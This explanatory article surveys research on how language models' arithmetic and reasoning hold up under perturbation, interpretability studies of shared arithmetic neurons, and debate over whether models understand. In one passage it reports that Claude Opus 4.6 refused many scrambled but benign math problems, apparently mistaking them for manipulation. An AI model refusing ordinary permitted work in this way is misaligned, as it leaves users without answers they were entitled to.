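The eight models didn't all fail in the same way. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code and left the arithmetic to a computer. Gemma-2B's disappeared when the worked examples in its prompt listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests it had trouble tracking what each number referred to. Only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, seemed to depend purely on patterns from their training data. Długosz and colleagues inferred these causes from the models' answers, without examining their activations.

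### How newer models cope

Stronger models have largely overcome the weaknesses that these tests exposed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models in that study mostly handled paraphrases and format changes. Irrelevant information caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

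Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used much harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the numbers or the answers. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, mixed in the words of a second problem, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. For most of the disguises, the prompt explained how to decode the text. Accuracy fell by very different amounts:

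| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly refusals |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety training led it to mistake the scrambled text for an attempt at manipulation. If so, its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability, although a user who needed an answer would still not have got one.

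The open models' failures don't necessarily reflect weak mathematics either, since a model can fail this test because it can't read the problem. All the models handled changes of vocabulary relatively well, but the open ones had the most trouble when they had to reassemble words from scattered letters. Even Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down.

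Correct answers are also ambiguous evidence, because the problems were public and their answers hadn't changed. A model could decode the text, recognise the problem and recall the answer. GPT-5.4's and Gemini's scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence that they can cope with strange text but weaker evidence that they worked out the answers. Changing the numbers in the problems would test more directly whether they did.

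The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on olympiad problems after changes such as renaming variables, adding irrelevant information or putting the same mathematics in a different setting. These examples show that such failures still happen, but not how common they are.

Longer problems are harder to interpret because they usually need more steps, more text and more memory at once. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain complexity. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argued that the experiment's design confounded this result. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI instead attributed the collapse to a quirk in the training of models that are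 now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He was talking about his own company's products and gave no new test results to support the claim.

Golikov and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of difficulty by giving models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. Accuracy on the last problem fell in all five open models (7 billion to 120 billion parameters), while the closed models were less affected. In the open models whose attention they could measure, the middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. A model can apparently have a sound method for each problem and still become less reliable as its own text accumulates.

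*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a design that tests counterfactual rules and length together. It compares base 7 with base 10 at ten lengths, with 50 problems for each combination and 32 attempts at each problem. If accuracy falls with length in both bases, length is a problem in itself. If it falls much faster in base 7, the model probably depends on something specific to decimal arithmetic.

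### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

A model that solves "6 × 14" but fails when the same product appears in a story might use a different mechanism for each, or it might use one mechanism for both and fail to supply it with the right information. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested these possibilities in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote the same sums, differences, products and divisions as symbols, Python code and word problems, and required the models to answer immediately with a single token.

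For each format, the researchers used activation patching to rank the neurons at the final position by their effect on the answer. They did this in the later layers, from layer 16 in the 8B model, and only on problems the model got right. They then compared the top neurons from the three lists, $A$, $B$ and $C$, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in all three lists divided by the number in at least one:

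$$J=\frac{|A\cap B\cap C|}{|A\cup B\cup C|}$$

The score ranges from 0, when no neuron is in all three lists, to 1, when the lists are identical. The overlap was highest when each list contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell as the lists grew. This suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, and that the other neurons in the lists are more specific to one format.

Naganna and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the shared neurons matter. In the first, they kept those neurons and replaced all the other MLP neurons in the later layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping the shared neurons from lists of 100 to 500 per layer preserved nearly all of the support for the right answer. In the second, they replaced only the shared neurons, and that support fell quickly. Replacing random sets of the same size had much less effect. Both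 interventions left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the results concern only the late MLPs.

The third intervention used problems that the 8B model solved in one format but failed in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures occur because the shared circuit has the wrong activity, not because the model uses a different circuit.

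The transfer is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest, because many of the shared neurons respond to properties of the result, such as its range or remainder. Copying their activations may therefore give the model the correct answer directly. If so, the experiment shows that the formats share the last part of the computation, which turns a result into a token, but they could still compute that result differently. The earlier parts do seem to differ, since the sparse network that Mamidanna and colleagues found for direct arithmetic failed on word problems and code.

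The neurons' roles were similar across formats but often not identical. Naganna and colleagues sorted neurons into the heuristic families that Nikankin and colleagues had described, such as neurons for a range or a remainder, and allowed each neuron to belong to several. In the 8B model, the average overlap between a neuron's families in two formats was 0.75. But only 30.6% of shared neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, and this share ranged from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition.

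Sharing neurons also didn't make the models equally accurate in every format. The table shows how many of 2,520 multiplication problems each model solved:

| Model | Symbols | Code | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

So finding the same neurons behind the same answer isn't enough to predict reliability. The neurons may respond correctly to their input, but get the right input in code and the wrong input in a story.

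### Whether a second route makes a model safer

A second route can act as a backup, but it helps less the more often both routes fail on the same questions. If each route gives the wrong result on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of questions (10% of 10%).

Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared cause that makes both routes fail together. If $p$ is each route's total error rate, $s$ is the part due to the shared cause, and the remaining errors are independent, then

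$$P(\text{both fail})=s+\frac{(p-s)^2}{1-s}$$

With $p=0.10$ and $s=0.08$, this gives just over 8%. Each route is exactly as accurate as before, but the chance that both fail is eight times as high:

| Outcome | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither route fails | 81% | 88% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 4% |
| Both fail | 1% | 8% |

If either route is enough to produce the right answer, the model fails only when both do. Its error rate is then 8% if the routes' errors are mostly shared and 1% if they are independent. But if the model needs both routes, as when one supplies the rough size of a sum and the other its last digit, a failure in either can make the answer wrong. The model is then less reliable than either route alone, with an error rate of 12% if the errors are mostly shared and 19% if they are independent.

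Disagreement between routes could also serve as a warning if something detects it, but a model that only adds up logits does not. If the routes' errors were independent, a monitor that could read both results would detect disagreement on 18% of questions, and errors would go undetected on at most 1%. If the errors were mostly shared, they could go undetected on up to 8% of questions.

The routes in a model could plausibly go wrong for the same reason, because they all start from the same prompt. A typing error can affect everything that depends on the misspelt word. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems fell from 90% to 70% when the problems contained typing errors, even though it wrote out its steps. A single attention head that copies the wrong number could also cause errors in both a size path and a digit path.

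Combining written reasoning with code has the same weakness if both start from a single reading of the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found code execution to be the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic variants. This is likely because the computer runs the program exactly as written, even when the model has translated the problem incorrectly. Written reasoning sometimes recovers from the initial mistake.

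To tell which of the two cases holds, researchers would have to test whether each route supplies the right information when the other can't contribute, and count how many questions both routes fail on. Each route's average error rate isn't enough. In 1,000 questions, they should find about 10 joint failures if errors are independent and about 80 if most are shared. The questions would have to include altered numbers, strange wording and longer problems, because a shared cause of failure may be rare on familiar questions.

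Some questions are harder for both routes even if the routes share no component. Suppose each route errs on 2% of easy questions and 18% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Each route's average error rate is still 10%, but both fail on about 1.6% of questions rather than 1%. Researchers would therefore have to compare joint failures among questions of similar difficulty before attributing them to a shared mechanism. Disabling one route can also change how the other behaves, so they would need to check that the measurement hadn't caused the failures. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition paths examined individual prompts, so they can't provide a joint failure rate.

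### Understanding, or right for the wrong reasons

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model that uses many mechanisms to answer can understand what it is doing. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it can, at least in part. They think understanding means grasping connections, and their best example is the modular addition network, which replaced memorised sums with a principle that connects them.

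Othello-GPT is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers withheld from training every game that began with one opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still predicted legal moves in them. It kept an internal record of the board. When researchers changed the record of one piece, the network predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, which a list of memorised games couldn't explain.

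Othello-GPT uses heuristics too. Some of its neurons track how far the game has progressed and make moves at the edge of the board more likely near the end. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this doesn't cancel the understanding elsewhere in the network, and that people also combine principles with shortcuts. Their strongest point is that the relevant mechanisms pass causal tests, so their case for understanding doesn't rest on correct answers alone.

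But they don't conclude that we should trust models the way we trust someone who understands a subject. People can notice that a rule of thumb is failing and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. A language model's mechanisms seem to have no central control of this kind, and a crude heuristic can override a sound circuit, as when the believability of a syllogism's conclusion sometimes overrides its logic. A model's success across many questions therefore doesn't show whether a heuristic or a sound circuit produced a given answer.

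Critics of AI reasoning worry that a model can reach a correct answer by an unreliable process. A stopped clock is right twice a day, but it is unreliable because its reading doesn't depend on the time. Similarly, a heuristic can give a correct answer only because it happens to work on that question. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that a model's correct answers need to come from the right reasons if people are to trust it. In her own research, reasoning models solved some visual puzzles with superficial shortcuts.

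Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, a model writes text that makes a plausible solution easier to retrieve, and the text needn't describe a valid argument. In one of his laboratory's experiments, replacing a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't make the model worse at a formal task. He accepts that the models can achieve remarkable results, but thinks researchers too readily credit them with general procedures.

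Quanta Magazine also reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The model can't have memorised the solution, because nobody had found one. It could still have combined familiar steps in a new way, which Kambhampati would call stitching together a plausible result. A single proof doesn't show whether the model would use those steps reliably on another problem.

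The dispute is partly about words. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which earlier results determine the next step and when to stop. They therefore class late generalisation like that of the modular addition network as "comprehension", while Beckmann and Queloz call it principled understanding. Both descriptions are compatible with the network's ability to solve additions that were not in its training data.

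Success through heuristics is not success for the wrong reason if the heuristics together cover every case in some range, as a set of remainder patterns can for last digits. The critics' objection applies when the cues happen to work on the test but nothing makes them work on the next question. For Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, the practical requirement is that a system applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

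A system can also be reliable without people understanding how it works. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful even though researchers don't know which statistical associations it relies on. Bubeck similarly argues for judging reasoning models by the problems they solve. This works best in mathematics and programming, where people can check a proof or run the code without knowing how the model produced it. When people can't check an answer independently, the model's earlier correct answers are a reason to trust it only if the process that produced them also works on the new question.
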